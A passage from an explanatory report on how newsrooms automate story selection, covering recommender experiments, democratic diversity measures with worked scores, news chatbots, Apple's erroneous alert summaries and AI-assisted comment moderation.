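Editors can override the ranking by pinning a story to the top. A pinned story stays there for every reader until someone unpins it, so the team added boosting as a less rigid option. A boosted story also starts at the top, but moves down at a rate editors set in advance until the bandit algorithm takes over. Editors also worried that the algorithm would bury less popular stories. Each story in a block can now have an exposure minimum, the number of times the page must show it before the algorithm determines its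 position.

Such a minimum loses some clicks, but it also gives the bandit data to learn from. If 3% of readers would click one story and 2% would click another, 100 showings of each will produce about three clicks for the first and two for the second. Chance could easily reverse that order. By the usual statistical standards, it takes nearly 4,000 showings of each story to tell them apart reliably.

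Some of the newsroom's objections were more practical. Reporters could not tell whether their stories were on the home page, because the software moves a story down once a reader has read it, and they had read their own. The team built a browser extension that lists every story in each block. After the paper automated its features block in the spring of 2024, editors had to update it a third less often. Yang also reports higher engagement but gives no figure.

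Excluding stories takes more foresight than promoting them. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers and product owners at nine news organisations, seven of which personalise. Nearly all of them rely on rules they have agreed on with editors. At one organisation, the recommender paired a report of arson attacks at a New York synagogue with an item about Holocaust Memorial Day. The texts shared a subject, but editors thought the pairing might be inappropriate. A rule against such a pairing is easy to write once someone has seen it. At another organisation, different teams had written their own versions of a rule that keeps political programmes out of certain recommendations, so an editor who wanted to change the policy would have had to find every version.

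Rating every story is also work, and a language model could do some of it. YepNews describes a "Public Service Algorithm" that European public broadcasters use to have a model assess articles for qualities such as depth and diversity of voices. But *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini matched people's ratings of newsworthiness only roughly, usually to within one point. A reporter who used the system got less help with finer judgments, such as whether an item was worth her time. Newer models may well do better.

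An error of one point on a five-point scale, a quarter of the range, can still change the order. If a model rates the council budget 0.65 instead of 0.9, the celebrity story leads whenever *w* is above 0.47, so a newsroom that had set *w* at 0.5 would lead with the wrong story.

### Editor against algorithm

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports an experiment that compared an editor's choices with an algorithm's at a large German news site between December 2017 and May 2018. Each time a reader visited the home page, the site randomly filled the fourth position with either the editor's choice, which was the same for everyone, or the article that an algorithm predicted the reader was most likely to click. The algorithm chose from about 80 articles that editors had already put on the page.

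On a simple average, the algorithm's choices got 1.1% fewer clicks than the editor's. But when Claussen and colleagues compared the same reader's visits under the algorithm and under the editor, the algorithm did about 4% better. The results probably differ because of people who visited only once, who made up about a fifth of the sample. The algorithm had no data on them, and the second comparison excludes them because they saw only one version.

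| What the algorithm had to work with | Clicks on its choice, compared with the editor's |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 earlier visits by the reader | Fewer |
| About 5 earlier visits | Slightly more |
| 50 earlier visits | 18.5% more |
| More than 50 earlier visits | About the same advantage as at 50 |
| No new personal data for six days | 11% fewer |

The last row comes from an accident. A programmer had written the year 2017 into the code, so in the first days of January 2018 the system received no new data on what people were reading. Although the algorithm had several weeks of data on some readers, it fell behind the editor within days. It did less badly for readers it had a lot of data on.

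The editor also had the advantage when the news was surprising. An editor can tell that a breakthrough in political talks matters before any reader has clicked on the story. Claussen and colleagues found that the algorithm's slot got fewer clicks on politics on days when Germany's coalition talks took a sudden turn, and fewer clicks on sport on days with gold medals in the Winter Olympics.

In *The Editor and the Algorithm*, the later version of their study, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) calculate that the best mix of editor and algorithm could bring up to 13% more clicks. A site could come close to this mix by showing new visitors the editor's page and regular readers a personalized one, and by showing everyone the editor's page when big news breaks.

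The experiment measured whether the algorithm or the editors got more clicks, not whether readers ended up better informed, so it doesn't show that the algorithm is a better editor for regular readers. The algorithm filled only the fourth slot, which gets about 3% of the site's clicks, and it chose from a pool that editors had already selected. Its only goal was clicks, and Claussen and colleagues think the editors' goal was not very different, because the site depends on advertising and its staff watch the traffic figures closely. The potential financial gain was also modest for a site with 20 million monthly visitors. If the whole page had gained as much as the fourth slot, the site would have earned about $18,000 more a month, a decent return compared with roughly $7,000 for a data scientist.

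Aftenposten's test is newer and larger in one respect, because the personal score affected most of the page. For 34 days in the winter of 2023–24, half of about 58,000 subscribers got the old ranking and half got the new one. The share of displayed articles that subscribers clicked rose from 52.4% to 60.1%, an increase of 14.6%. (These shares are so high partly because the analysis left out articles that nobody clicked.)

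Clicks per subscriber, however, rose by only 1.2%, from about 11.8 to 11.9 over the whole period. The click rate rose mainly because subscribers scrolled less and saw 11.7% fewer articles. Even with no extra clicks, that would have raised the rate by 13%. Holzleitner and colleagues see the reduced scrolling as a benefit, since people found what they wanted sooner. This is plausible, but people also learn what is going on from headlines they don't click, and these subscribers saw fewer of them.

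The test also compared two algorithms with each other. Both groups saw the same hand-placed articles at the top, and the analysis excluded those articles, so the test does not show how the software would have performed against an editor.

Companies' own figures are usually more impressive. Aftenposten has since personalised more than 90% of its front page, and in 2025 its data analyst Hanna Lind Jørgensen told The Fix that clicks per user had risen by 65% in a year. There was no control group, and the paper changed other things too. Since the controlled test found an increase of 1.2%, personalisation is unlikely to have caused most of the rise. INMA's *Trusting the Machine* (2026), an award entry by the Norwegian publisher Amedia, reports that fully automated front pages raised the click rate by 16%. It does not describe the comparison, and Aftenposten's result shows that the click rate can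 rise that much with hardly any additional reading.

Editors and algorithms may be most useful for different stories. In *Empowering Editors*, Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues analysed a month of data from VG, another Norwegian newspaper, where editors and an algorithm both choose paywalled lifestyle, sport and celebrity articles for the front page. Editors mostly chose a few articles with wide appeal, while the algorithm chose many more, including some for small groups of readers. Readers clicked 3% of the algorithm's choices and 2% of the editors'. The figures are rounded and the positions weren't randomised, so the real gap might be very small.

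A news recommender can give more weight to an editorial goal without driving readers away. In *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks*, Lu, Dumitrache and Graus (2020) adjusted the recommender of a Dutch financial newspaper to favour newer articles. According to Holzleitner and colleagues, the recommendations became fresher with no significant loss of accuracy. The test lasted ten days and involved about 1,100 readers, so it could have missed a small loss.

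### What clicks can and cannot show

One argument for using audience data is that editors are not typical readers. David Caswell, who advises newsrooms on AI, worked for the BBC during Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union. "We missed Brexit," he told the Reuters Institute. He says nobody in the newsroom saw that half the country was furious with the status quo, because they all lived inside the M25, the motorway that encircles London. Adding more editors with the same background would not have helped, however good their judgment.

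Data can also correct smaller blind spots. A data scientist told Kareem and colleagues about a newsletter whose editors left out cryptocurrency because most readers didn't care about it. When software began choosing some of the items, the few interested readers could get cryptocurrency news without others having to see it. *I am an editor, what can AI do for me?* describes a publication that used Sophi, software that scores articles by their commercial value. The scores showed demand for opinion pieces, so the publication started a Saturday opinion section that now earns good advertising revenue.

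Click data might not have warned the BBC about Brexit, because people can click only on what a site publishes. If the newsroom ran few stories about anger outside London, those stories would have drawn few clicks in total, and editors might have taken this as confirmation that the subject was minor. Letters, searches that returned no results, and surveys of people who don't use the BBC would probably have been more useful. Caswell's example is a better argument for finding out what the public thinks than for giving more weight to predicted clicks.

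Clicks also depend on where a story is already placed. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026) reports two experiments, with 166 and 204 participants, in which people chose articles from randomly ordered lists and a story's position affected their choices. In the second experiment, the lists also showed likes and shares, which influenced choices on every topic, though the researchers had exaggerated the differences between high and low counts.

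Suppose two stories are equally interesting, but the top position gets twice as many clicks as the one below. After an hour, the upper story has 1,000 clicks and the lower one 500. Ranking by popularity then keeps the upper story on top, and the original placement, which may have been arbitrary, looks like the readers' choice. A site can avoid this by swapping the two stories for a random share of visitors and comparing their clicks in the same position.

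Even a perfect measure of interest would not measure importance. A council budget may affect every household in town and still attract fewer readers than a celebrity divorce. *Auditing News Curation Systems* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2019) compared two sections of the Apple News app over two months. Apple's editors chose more stories about policy and international events, while its algorithm chose more about celebrities and entertainment. This is unsurprising, since the algorithm filled a section called "Trending Stories", but the comparison shows what a front page might look like with *w* close to one.

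Audience data need not mean clicks. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO asks thousands of people a day about the public value of what they have watched, and uses the answers as a weight in its recommender, as *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) describes. Someone who enjoyed a quiz show and was bored by a documentary on pensions can still say that the documentary was worth making. (Which public goals a recommender should serve, such as a diversity of views, is a question of its own.)

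Someone has to interpret whatever a newsroom measures. Martin Schori, who was in charge of editorial AI at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, told the Reuters Institute that women did not read much of the paper's politics coverage. He thinks it more likely that they don't like the way the paper covers politics than that they don't like politics.

Whichever explanation is right, a recommender that learns from clicks will show women less politics. It can do this without data on gender, because it can learn the pattern from each reader's history. If Schori is right, the paper then loses readers it could have won, and its data will seem to support the decision. To test this, the paper could write up the same vote in parliament twice, once as a contest between party leaders and once as a change to hospital waiting times, and show each version to a random half of its female readers. If the second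 version did much better, the paper would have a reason to change its coverage before it changed the ranking.

### How the numbers change the newsroom

Editors see traffic figures too, so data can shape the front page even where people choose every story. *For The New York Times the homepage is a symbol* describes editors who constantly looked for signs of what readers found engaging, then moved a story up or presented it differently. The article dates from the years before the paper automated much of its homepage.

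The influence of such signals on editors is difficult to measure. At the German site, Claussen and colleagues found that subjects which attracted more clicks got more places on the home page, and took this as a sign that editors pursue traffic. But a place on the home page brings clicks, so the same pattern would appear even if editors never looked at traffic figures. A better test would change the figures that editors see, for instance by hiding them on random days, and compare the resulting home pages.

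Metrics can also lead reporters to write different stories. At the publication that used Sophi, investigative reporters began to write about their methods, and these articles were popular. The site also published more at weekends, and engagement rose by 54% in three weeks. Some of that increase would have come from publishing more, regardless of the scores.

Small choices in how a metric is calculated can mislead people who trust it. An engineer told Kareem and colleagues that "most read" lists usually count the last 24 hours. At four in the afternoon, yesterday's biggest story is likely to lead the list because it has had more time to collect clicks. An editor who uses the list to decide what to follow up will be a day behind.

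Journalists can also game the system for short-term gains, so Holzleitner and colleagues recommend regular monitoring. Aftenposten's score is open to this because journalists set the news value that helps determine an article's place. A reporter whose bosses judge her by page views has a reason to rate her story highly. If all her colleagues do the same, the ratings bunch at the top of the scale and barely distinguish between stories, as happens when cautious editors rate everything in the middle.

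*From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026) is the most detailed study of how a scoring system affects a newsroom. It draws on fieldwork between 2018 and 2023 at Sveriges Radio, where editors assigned the scores. Reporters spent less time at their desks and worked harder to give listeners a sense of place, because both earned higher ratings. Zachrison had been proud of the same effect in 2020. The study concludes that the system changed the organisation mainly through its rating categories, and less by sorting the news.

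The ratings also let managers audit their staff's work continuously and step in when a desk's figures looked wrong. An earlier article on the same project, *Managing Public Service*, found that managers valued the data for several purposes besides ordering the news. A station that wants more reporting from neglected towns can use the data to see whether it is getting any. But a reporter considering a week in the office reading court files will know that the resulting story, even if important, may meet few of the broadcaster's listed values.

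## Setting democratic goals for automated selection

When Sveriges Radio chose the values that its editors would rate, it also decided what its news was for. An editor needs a decision like that to supervise a recommender. Suppose she learns, a month before an election, that 80% of the party mentions in the recommended stories were of the governing party. This might be a fault in the recommender, or the government might have made most of the news. She can't judge which unless someone has written down what the recommender should achieve.

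"More diversity" is too vague a goal for automated selection. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) distinguishes descriptive diversity, which is how much the items in a list differ, from normative diversity, which is how well the list serves a social goal such as including different voices. A list with a football report, a recipe and a storm warning is descriptively diverse but of little use to a voter. Many of the social goals come from theories of democracy, which differ on what citizens need from the news.

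### What four theories would put on the page

According to Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, the media have two jobs in a democracy, to inform citizens and to provide a forum where different ideas meet. A recommender can help inform citizens but damage the forum, because readers who each get the news they need may no longer have much news in common. Helberger works out what a recommender would do under three theories of democracy and sketches a fourth.

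Under liberal theories, a reader is free to click mostly on football and to prefer political articles that favour the government, as long as she knows enough to vote. A liberal recommender would follow her interests, add the main political issues as an election approached, and let her change its settings. It would give popular ideas more prominence than unpopular ones but would not deliberately exclude any. Helberger cites the "burglar alarm" standard, under which the media need not keep everyone informed about everything but must alert them to acute problems.

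Citizens have greater responsibilities in participatory theories of democracy, so a participatory recommender would also show a reader what she ought to know. It would nudge her from football towards politics, represent the main parties and groups in proportion, and add background she can understand. It could recommend emotional articles if they got people involved.

A deliberative recommender would present competing views calmly and give them equal space, because deliberative theories hold that people form their opinions by arguing with others. It would show a reader who supports the government a good case against it. Personalisation is useful here because different articles challenge different readers.

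Helberger only sketches the critical recommender, which would favour people the news usually leaves out and use provocative articles to unsettle readers' assumptions. She thinks it is unlikely to develop under normal market conditions.

A front page can therefore succeed under one theory and fail under another, and Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard". Even filter bubbles, in which people see only what suits them, are not always bad. A farmer who reads everything about agricultural policy and little else might take part in that debate better informed. A marginalised group might need a space of its own before it speaks to a wider public. From a deliberative point of view, the problem is that both have lost contact with people who disagree with them.

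All the models except the liberal one involve steering readers, and the line between informing and manipulating them is hard to draw. *Towards a Normative Perspective on Journalistic AI* (Helberger, van Drunen and colleagues, 2022) discusses an argument by the legal scholar Judith Vermeulen that people's freedom to receive information includes deciding which ideas to receive. A recommender that promotes diversity can interfere with that freedom, even if it is well meant.

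This objection is too broad if it applies to any selection that readers did not choose, because it would then also count against a newspaper's front page, which editors have always had to select. It is stronger against a deliberative recommender that challenges each reader individually, because the software must first infer that reader's politics. A publisher could avoid most of that problem by showing everyone the opposing articles side by side, which requires no profiles.

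### Turning a goal into a number

*RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to check whether a recommender meets such a goal. A publisher must choose which feature of the articles to count, which mix to compare it with, and whether the difference should be small or large. The approach builds on five measures from *Recommenders with a mission* (2020). Calibration compares the topics or difficulty of a reader's recommendations with what she has read before. Fragmentation compares the recommendations different readers get. The other three measures concern how emotional the articles are (activation), which viewpoints or parties appear in them (representation), and whether people from minority groups appear in them (alternative voices).

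Suppose that every political article in the pool mentions one of three parties. Half mention party A, 30% party B and 20% party C, but a recommender's list gives them 80%, 15% and 5%. For each party, let *p* be its share of the target mix, *q* its share of the list and *m* the average of the two. Adding up over the parties (Σ), the score is

√[½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)]

The quantity under the root is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The score is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. With the pool as the target, party A adds 0.025 to the sum, B adds 0.018 and C adds 0.035. The total is 0.078, so the score is its square root, 0.28. Party C contributes most because it lost three-quarters of its share, even though A's share changed by twice as many points.

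The same list gets a very different score if the goal changes:

| Goal | Target for A, B and C | Score of the 80/15/5 list |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal: match what the reader already reads | 80/15/5, if that is her history | 0 |
| Participatory: match the pool | 50/30/20 | 0.28 |
| Deliberative: give each party equal space | 33/33/33 | 0.43 |
| Critical: reverse the pool's emphasis | 19/32/48 | 0.56 |

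The targets follow Vrijenhoek and colleagues, who would, however, match the liberal reader's topics rather than her parties. As *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) notes, such a score is not good or bad in itself. An editor can use it to see how far the list is from the target she chose, whether the gap is growing, and which of two recommenders comes closer.

The order of the list matters too, because readers are much more likely to see the top than the bottom. Vrijenhoek and colleagues therefore weight each article by one divided by its rank. In a list of ten, the first article gets 34% of the total weight and the last about 3%.

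Suppose five of the ten articles mention A, three mention B and two mention C, so that by count the list matches the pool exactly. But if A's articles fill the top five places, A gets 78% of the weight, B 15% and C 7%, for a score of 0.25, nearly as far from the target as the 80/15/5 list. The editor can fix this by reordering the same articles. She leaves one of A's articles first, puts B's second, fourth and sixth and C's third and fifth, and moves A's other four to the bottom. The weighted shares are then about 50/31/18, and the score falls to 0.02.

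### What an editor can't learn from the score

The score does not show the direction of a difference. A list that gives the parties 25%, 25% and 50% also scores 0.28 against the pool, although it halves A's share instead of raising it. An editor needs to see the shares beside the score, or she may adjust the list in the wrong direction.

This matters most when a publisher wants a list that differs from its pool. *D-RDW* (2025) describes a method for steering recommendations towards a chosen mix and tests it on data from the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet. Because its pool did not mention parties equally, the paper treats a large difference from the pool as a success. In the three-party example, however, a list that mentions only party A differs more from the pool (0.56) than a list with equal shares does (0.16), so a publisher that wants equal shares should measure the distance to equal shares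 instead.

Matching the pool of available articles is a doubtful goal if the newsroom neglects a party. When reporters rarely cover party C, a recommender that matches their output gets a perfect score while passing the neglect on to readers. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest using an outside standard, such as the parties' shares of government or what competitors publish, but someone must defend the choice. Seats in parliament favour parties that did well at the last election. Equal shares depend on which parties are counted, so adding a tiny fourth party would cut the target for each of the other three from a third to a quarter.

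The labels may also be wrong. A report on the arrest of party C's treasurer counts as a mention of party C, just like an article on its housing policy. To find minority voices in articles from Microsoft's news site, Vrijenhoek and colleagues looked for people whose names their software could not link to a Wikipedia page. This rule counts an obscure company spokesman as a minority voice but excludes a famous member of a minority. The researchers call it "largely oversimplified". A current language model could do much better, but editors would still have to decide which groups to count and check a sample of the labels.

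Small choices about labels can also change the result. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues compared the same recommendations with readers' histories, the average difference was about 0.6 using broad categories such as sport and about 0.8 using subcategories such as baseball. A publisher that changed its categories between two reports could easily mistake the resulting shift in the score for a change in its recommender.

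Once people know the measure, they can game it. If the system promotes articles that mention party C, a reporter can add a sentence about C to the end of a story, and a press officer can supply that sentence. Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn about outsiders who exploit a measure, and about "ethics-washing", where a publisher keeps a measure only to show that it has one. An editor who read 30 of the promoted articles each month would probably notice token mentions, because an editor can see whether a party's position is part of the story.

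### What readers do with a more diverse list

A list can fully meet its target even if readers ignore half of it. Vrijenhoek and colleagues cite research in which more diversity did not necessarily make recommendations less relevant, but their own tests used records of past clicks. *D-RDW* also used past clicks, and reached the best results on nearly all of its democratic measures without showing its lists to any readers. Past clicks are a poor guide to how readers would respond to these lists, because they come from people who saw a different selection.

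Media professionals at a workshop held by the European research project AI4Media (2023) complained that existing benchmarks for recommenders rely on click rates or simplistic ideas of diversity. They had no good way to compare recommenders built for editorial values with one another.

Gupta (2025), in *How Denmark’s Ekstra Bladet used AI to boost subscriptions by 35%*, reports on a publisher whose recommenders predict readers' interests within editorial limits. The growth suggests that such limits need not ruin the business, but it doesn't show what they cost it. To find out, Ekstra Bladet would have to run the same recommender without the limits for some readers.

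A live test should measure what people read as well as what they see. Suppose a site shows ten articles per visit, nine on familiar subjects, each opened by 10% of readers, and one on a smaller party, opened by 4%. It then replaces two of the familiar articles with articles on smaller parties. Over 100 visits, total clicks fall from 94 to 82, because readers open 20 fewer familiar articles and eight more about smaller parties. A dashboard would show a 13% loss of clicks, but an editor with a participatory goal might accept this loss to triple the readership of articles on smaller parties.

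The loss could be smaller if, for example, better headlines led more people to open the new articles. The Dutch financial newspaper favoured fresher articles without a significant drop in accuracy, but a reader who doesn't mind newer stories may still object to more stories about a party she dislikes.

A small rise in cancellations is harder to rule out. If 2% of subscribers normally cancel in a month, a test needs roughly 80,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise to 2.2%. Aftenposten's 34-day test had about 58,000 people in total. A smaller publisher would have to run its test for many months, or accept that monthly cancellations might rise by a tenth without it noticing the cause.

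Clicks are also a poor measure of attitudes. Readers may open an article they disagree with, become angry and leave more certain of their original view. A publisher with a deliberative goal would need to assign readers to the two lists at random and survey both groups afterwards, for instance by asking them to state the other side's argument in terms its supporters would accept.

### Denmark's Values Compass

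JP/Politikens set its purpose before choosing a measure. From October 2020 to June 2024, it worked with university researchers on Platform Intelligence in News, a project with a team of about 17 people. Copenhagen Business School's *Danish media take control* describes the aim as giving news publishers better control of their data and their use of AI.

One result was the Values Compass, a guide to developing AI for a newsroom. Kasper Lindskow, who managed the project, told the Reuters Institute that developers should first define the publisher's role in society without referring to any technology. They then connect that role with four groups of values: reader values, such as people's control over their news; the journalistic values of any newsroom; business values, which concern revenue; and technical values, such as accuracy and robustness.

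In the Reuters Institute's *These Nordic newsrooms pioneered AI independently of Big Tech*, Lindskow explains how this changed the recommenders. They predict what readers want, but within limits agreed by editors and developers. Some types of article, such as reports of violent crime, are never recommended, and some topics have a maximum number of articles. The team had also built software that estimates which emotions an article evokes in readers, but banned recommenders from using those estimates because the team thought it was wrong for a system to target emotions directly.

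The ban on using emotion as an input is sensible, but a recommender can favour anger without any data on emotions. If readers click on angry articles, the software can learn to favour articles with the same subjects and phrases. To check for this without lifting the ban, the publisher would need to keep its emotion software for audits and compare how emotional the recommended articles are with the pool of available articles, as RADio's activation measure does.

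In Helberger's terms, the result is mostly liberal, with some limits that a deliberative publisher would also like. An editor can enforce a cap on crime stories without deciding what should replace them, which makes caps easier to agree on than a target mix. But celebrity stories may fill the gap, so a publisher that wants readers to encounter opposing views has to state that goal separately.

Ekstra Bladet has also worked on the next step, building measures, in joint design sessions that Vrijenhoek covers in a chapter of her thesis. This fits the procedure in *RADio*, in which editors, developers, managers and business staff first agree on the recommender's purpose and then on what to measure. The procedure takes longer than asking an engineer to "add diversity", but without it the engineer would have to guess which kind of diversity to add.

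### Who should hold the weights

Van Drunen and Fechner (2022) argue in *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in an Automated Media System* that whoever designs the software gains influence over editorial choices. Editors cannot approve each personalised list, so they have to shape the recommender in advance, together with engineers, product owners and sometimes outside companies. A small technical choice can settle an editorial question. In the list of ten articles above, the score is 0 if every place counts equally and 0.25 if higher places count more. An engineer who chose the simpler equal weighting would have hidden the problem from the editor, probably without knowing it.

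Commercial departments can have a similar effect by choosing what counts as success. If a marketing team sets the recommender to increase subscriptions and gossip sells them, the recommender will promote more gossip without anybody telling an editor to run it. Van Drunen and Fechner point out that complete independence is neither possible nor desirable, since journalism needs money and has to answer to the public. Business staff could reasonably propose a change and present its expected revenue, and a named editor could accept or refuse it. *Protecting public interest journalism while personalising the news* (Gartry, 2024) likewise lists breaking down organisational silos among the steps for building public-interest values into rankings.

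A vendor is harder to overrule than an in-house team. Lindskow warns that vendors' recommenders may pursue revenue above all, and he considers internal alignment the best reason for a publisher to build its own. Many local papers can't afford a 17-person team, but they could still insist on a contract that lets them see the recommender's goals, change its weights and export its lists for an independent check. Factchequeado, a US fact-checking organisation, negotiated regular automated tests with its chatbot supplier and also runs its own evaluation every two weeks.

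Regulators should probably stay away from the mix itself. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, states must protect the media's independence from private power as well as refrain from interfering with it, so law has a part in preventing an owner or a dominant technology company from taking control. But a state that could set the share of each party in a recommender could also favour its own. Van Drunen and Fechner cite a Russian law that controls what news aggregators show by restricting their sources, without touching their algorithms. (The duties that publishers already have are a matter for a later section.)

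That leaves readers, who have little influence over the software though they have the best claim to decide what they read. *I must have clicked on something* (2026) finds that users of personalised news come to see themselves as partly responsible for what a site shows them. This sense of responsibility is unfair to someone who can't see or change the weights. It may also protect the publisher, because a reader who blames her own clicks for a narrow selection won't complain to the editor.

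JP/Politikens told readers when an algorithm affected their news and invited them to respond. None did, although when researchers asked, readers said they cared. Offering controls therefore won't give a publisher a mandate from its audience, and the default setting will decide what most people see. Editors should choose that default, publish their reasons and let readers change it. A reader could turn off personalisation or ask for more opposing views, but everyone would still get the few stories that editors consider essential. If she asked for less politics a week before an election, an editor guided by a liberal model of democracy would agree but keep the main campaign issues, while one guided by a participatory model would try once more to interest her.

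## Chatbots, alerts, comments and personalised versions

A recommender usually chooses among finished stories, which an editor could have read. A chatbot writes its answer only after a reader asks a question, so nobody can approve it first. The same is true when a phone shortens an alert by itself or when software rewrites a story for one reader. Readers' comments can be checked before publication, but there are often too many for moderators to read them all.

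| | What goes in | What comes out | Where a person can act | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | A question and a set of documents | An answer for one reader | Choosing the documents, testing, reading conversations afterwards | The answer is missing, out of date or wrong for that reader |
| Shortened alert | A publisher's notifications | A line on a locked screen | Testing the software or switching it off | A true headline becomes a false one under the publisher's name |
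| Comment moderation | Comments, and moderators' past decisions | Comments that appear, wait or disappear | Setting thresholds, deciding unclear cases, hearing appeals | Abuse gets through, or a fair comment vanishes |
| Personalised versions | One finished story and a description of the audience | Dozens or thousands of versions | Marking what every version must keep, checking samples | A version is accurate but leaves out something essential |

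### A chatbot for immigration questions

Chat Migrante is a free WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions in Spanish about US immigration, such as how to apply for a visa or what rights someone has if immigration officers detain them. Factchequeado (2025) launched it in March 2025. A language model writes the answers, but it is supposed to rely only on a database of Factchequeado's articles and official documents that its editors picked. According to the Online Journalism Awards entry *ChatMigrante*, it can also use government tables, for example to work out how long military visas took to process in 2012.

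A closed set of sources keeps out rumours and the websites of people who sell fake legal help, but not outdated information. Factchequeado updates the database weekly, so a rule change at a random time takes three and a half days on average to reach the chatbot, unless the editors make an extra update. An answer can also be true in general but wrong for the person asking because she left out an important detail, such as an earlier deportation order. Factchequeado rightly tells users that the chatbot does not replace a lawyer, but people who can't afford a lawyer may rely on it anyway.

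The supplier's automated tests and Factchequeado's own fortnightly evaluations, which the Reuters Institute describes, can each find things the other would miss. An automated test can put the same few hundred questions to the chatbot after every change and show that a previously correct answer is now wrong, but it covers only questions that someone thought to include. A person who reads real conversations can discover that users are asking about something else, or that they misunderstand an answer that would pass any test.

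Chat Migrante is small enough for people to check many of its answers. Factchequeado says the chatbot has helped more than 2,300 families. If each family asked five questions and each answer took a minute to check, one person working full time could check them all in about five weeks.

The Brazilian fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos built a similar chatbot, FátimaGPT, on its own archive. According to Nieman Lab, 94% of the answers that Aos Fatos analysed in the first weeks of the beta test were adequate and none contained a factual mistake. The other 6% were "insufficient", meaning that the archive held the answer but the chatbot did not give it. A missing answer is less embarrassing than a wrong one, but someone who asks about a filing deadline and learns nothing may still miss the deadline. Finding no mistakes also does not prove much if the sample was small. If 100 answers contained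 no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

A chatbot can at least pass questions it can't answer to a person. Factchequeado (2026) has a more general chatbot, on WhatsApp since 2022 and on Instagram since March 2026, that sends such questions to the editorial team, which then publishes something on the subject. Editors who keep receiving questions they have already answered will also learn that the software is failing to find their articles. This works only if the software detects that it has no answer, because editors don't receive the question if it writes a plausible answer instead.

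### False headlines under the BBC's name

In December 2024, Apple's AI software wrongly summarised the BBC's notifications, and some iPhone owners received an alert, next to the BBC's logo, that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, journalists and others also found inaccurate summaries of headlines from Sky News, the New York Times and the Washington Post.

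No human was in the loop for individual summaries, so it seems no one could have stopped that alert. The BBC's editors had approved the original, but the software rewrote it after they sent it out, and they couldn't see the new wording. Apple's staff couldn't see it either, because a fairly small model on the phone itself writes the summaries, as The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* explains. The reader saw the alert but had no particular reason to doubt the BBC.

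Apple had control over the feature as a whole but was slow to use it. The BBC complained in December and got no response until January, when Apple promised an update that would make clearer which text was a summary. Apple suspended summaries for all news and entertainment apps in mid-January 2025, only after more criticism. For other apps, it put summaries in italics and, as MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) describes, let users turn them off for individual apps from the lock screen.

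The BBC could do little except complain, and even a second alert correcting the first would have gone through the same software. The obvious remedy is a setting that lets publishers block summaries of their own alerts, since errors damage the publisher's reputation and its staff will probably hear about them first. Apple instead let users decide whether to switch on news summaries when it brought the feature back in a test version of iOS 26. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Giving users the choice is welcome, but the advice to verify is odd, because people read alerts to avoid opening every article, and anyone who checked each summary would be better off without them.

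A test before release would have been more useful than a warning. Apple could have run several thousand old news alerts through the model and paid journalists to compare each summary with the original. This would have shown roughly how often to expect an inaccurate headline, though no test can establish the "zero risk" that Reporters Without Borders demanded before the feature could be switched on.

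Outsiders later did something similar for bias, using the access to the model that Apple gives developers. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports that the model's summaries of 200 invented news stories mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was white, 64% when Black, and more than 80% when Hispanic or Asian. In 70,000 scenarios where a pronoun could refer to either of two people, the model assigned it to a particular profession 77% of the time, and two-thirds of those choices followed gender stereotypes. The figures for real alerts may differ because the test stories were artificial. A reader who gets ten alerts a day would not notice such a pattern, so Apple would not learn of it by waiting for complaints.

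Complaints are also a poor substitute for a record of what the software produced. Apple asks users to report bad output through a button and says it may use the reports to improve its products, but its support staff can't see the reports or the text that prompted them. Running the model on the phone protects people's privacy, which matters when the same software summarises their messages, but it also means nobody can count how many people saw a false headline.

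### Sorting readers' comments

People can still make some individual decisions about comments. In 2017 the New York Times had 14 moderators for about 12,000 comments a day, according to Digiday's *How The New York Times moderates 12,000 comments a day*. If all 14 worked an eight-hour shift, each had about 34 seconds per comment. At that rate the paper could open only about 10% of its stories to comments, and it wanted to reach 80%.

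The usual solution is triage, in which software scores each comment by how likely a moderator would be to reject it. The software handles the clear cases and leaves the uncertain ones to moderators, who can also overrule it. Suppose it publishes the 7,200 comments with the lowest scores, rejects the 1,200 with the highest and sends the other 3,600 to the moderators, who now have nearly two minutes for each. If 2% of the comments it publishes break the rules and 3% of those it rejects are acceptable, it wrongly publishes 144 comments and wrongly rejects 36.

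Appeals can correct only the second kind of mistake, and only when the commenter appeals. If a quarter of the 36 appeal, the outlet restores nine comments. The 144 abusive comments stay up until a reader reports them. An outlet that counts successful appeals will therefore learn something about its unfair rejections, but not about the abuse it has published.

Jigsaw, a Google technology incubator, trained a model for the Times on 16 million comments that the paper's moderators had already judged. Rajadesingan explains in *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* (2026) that the system showed new comments as dots on a chart, arranged by their chance of rejection. Moderators read a sample from different parts of the chart and decided what to publish. If they approve a whole group after reading a few of its comments, a person is still in the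 loop for the group, though most of its comments may be published without anyone reading them.

Rajadesingan compared the paper's comment sections before and after the change. The share of articles open to comments rose significantly, most in soft news and less on contentious social issues. The published comments were much the same as before on eight measures of quality, such as coherence and substance, with some differences between sections. People who already commented a lot commented more, and moderately active commenters became a larger share of the total.

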